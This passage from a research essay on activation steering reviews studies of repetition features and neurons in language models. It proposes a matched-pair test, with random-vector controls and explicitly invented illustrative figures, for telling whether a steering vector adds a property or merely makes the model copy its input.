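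Later studies have found more specific effects. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) boosted sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons in three models. Boosting their repetition features increased repetition, while boosting other features by the same amount did not. This difference follows partly from how they defined a repetition feature, so it is weaker evidence against the result for random neurons than it seems. They boosted each candidate feature and called it a repetition feature if the output's repetition score reached a threshold, so the other features were those that had failed to produce much repetition. A fair comparison has to use texts that were not used to select the features.

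Their score also counts words that recur within a text, so it detects loops but could be low for an output that copied the prompt's sentence once and then stopped. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that boosting its repetition features made normal outputs repetitive, and suppressing them reduced endless loops. It also connects these features with harmless repetition, such as repeating a user's question on request or reproducing the answer choices in a multiple-choice test. If the same features are involved in both loops and harmless repetition, a vector that happens to boost them could increase copying from the prompt without producing an obvious loop.

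Neurons involved in loops also help models use examples in a prompt. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to label another. One task was to label strings of letters by whether they had a repeating pattern like "XHXH". Setting repetition neurons in the late layers to zero reduced the share of patterned inputs the model labelled correctly by up to 60%. Switching off three or more induction heads also caused a large drop.

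The 2024 study suggested that neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer carry it out. Doan and colleagues dispute this, because removing the middle group did little harm to pattern recognition. But removing repetition neurons also made the model better at labelling inputs without a pattern, so some of the change could be a general shift towards the "no pattern" label. Since the experiment only removed activity, it doesn't show that boosting the same neurons would make a model copy its examples.

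Further training may also change a vector's effect on copying. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal patterns that accompany repetition in 23 models. It reports that training on example answers altered these patterns substantially, while training with rewards largely preserved them. The result of a copying check on a base model may therefore not hold for its fine-tuned version.

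### The same text with different activations

One small experiment shows why researchers can't recognise copying from the output alone. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether an ordinary prompt could put a model in the same internal state as steering does. An automatic search for such prompts typically produced ones that told the model to repeat the steered response and included part of it.

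In one experiment, an unsteered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was given a complete steered response in its prompt and told to copy it. The model reproduced the response word for word, but its activations at those positions did not match the ones from the steered run. The same text can therefore come from different internal processes.

The mismatch is weaker evidence about copying in particular, because Mishra and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that steered activations almost never coincide exactly with those from any prompt. We would therefore expect a mismatch whether the prompt tells the model to copy or leads it to the same words in some other way. They describe this check as preliminary and give no distances for it, so we can't tell whether prompts to copy brought the activations closer to the steered ones than other prompts did.

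Showing that a steered model's activations differ from those of an unsteered model that copies doesn't rule out that the steering vector causes copying. The steered activations contain the added vector, so they would differ even if the vector made the model copy its input. Changing the input and seeing how the output responds is more informative.

### A test for a vector that encodes copying

The following test is a new proposal, not a published protocol, and its figures are invented. It compares one vector's effects on inputs with and without the target property:

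1. Write pairs of inputs that differ only in the target property, such as "She walked to the station." and "She walks to the station."
2. Choose a prompt on which the unsteered model copies some inputs but not all. If it already copies everything, a copying vector has no room to increase the rate.
3. Run every input without steering, with the vector, and with at least 20 random-vector controls.
4. For each group of inputs, record how many outputs have the target property, how many are exact copies, and how many of the input's words they contain. Reduce verbs to their base form before counting shared words, so that "walked" matches "walks".

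Counting the words that an output shares with its input distinguishes an edited copy from a new sentence. For example, "She walked to the station" is not an exact copy of the present-tense input but contains all the same words once the verbs are in their base form.

The table shows what three explanations would predict for a supposed past-tense vector. The unsteered model copies 40% of its inputs and uses the past tense in 30% of its other outputs:

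| | Retention rate | Flip rate | Exact copies of past-tense inputs | Exact copies of present-tense inputs | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 18% | 40% | 40% | – |
| The vector adds the past tense | 88% | 68% | 40% | 20% | Little change from no steering |
| The vector makes the model copy | 93% | 3% | 90% | 90% | Little change from no steering |
| Any disturbance breaks the copying | 37% | 27% | 10% | 10% | Similar to the steering vector |

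The past-tense vector and the copying vector raise the retention rate by similar amounts, so that rate can't distinguish the first two explanations, but the flip rate can. The past-tense vector raises the flip rate from 18% to 68%, while the copying vector lowers it to 3%, because the model copies present-tense sentences that it would sometimes have replaced with past-tense ones. A test set of mostly past-tense inputs would hide this difference.

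A disturbance that breaks the copying moves the two rates closer together, because the outputs depend less on the input. The flip rate rises slightly, from 18% to 27%, but random vectors produce a similar rise. Random vectors also help test whether a disturbance can increase copying, which the results for random neurons make plausible. If they increase copying as much as the steering vector does, the increase comes from the disturbance and not from anything specific to the steering vector.

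The effect of a copying vector should be easy to detect. If the flip rate on 100 present-tense inputs fell from 18% to 3%, 16 inputs might have lost the past tense and one might have gained it. McNemar's test would then give a statistic of 13.2, which is clearly significant.

A vector may also encode both the past tense and copying. Suppose it raises copying to 70% for both kinds of input and puts 80% of the remaining outputs in the past tense. The flip rate is then 24%, only 6 points above the baseline, because the extra copying hides most of the effect on tense. Among outputs that aren't copies, however, the share in the past tense has risen from 30% to 80%. The inputs that the model doesn't copy may differ from those it does, but a gap that large would be hard to explain without an effect on tense.

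A vector could instead make the model follow the form of its input more closely without copying its words. The retention rate would rise and the flip rate would fall, as with a copying vector, but the numbers of exact copies and shared words would stay about the same. The fall in the flip rate therefore shows that inheritance has increased rather than the target property, and these two counts show which kind of inheritance it is.

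Some designs already rule out a vector that only increases copying. Klerings and colleagues removed the sentences that matched the target tense, so a vector that only increased exact copying would have lowered their scores on the repetition task. Where matched pairs are hard to write, as with a style or a topic, a simpler check is to apply the vector to an open prompt with no example of the target property. That prompt contains nothing useful to copy, so any gain over both the unsteered model and the random vectors must have another source.
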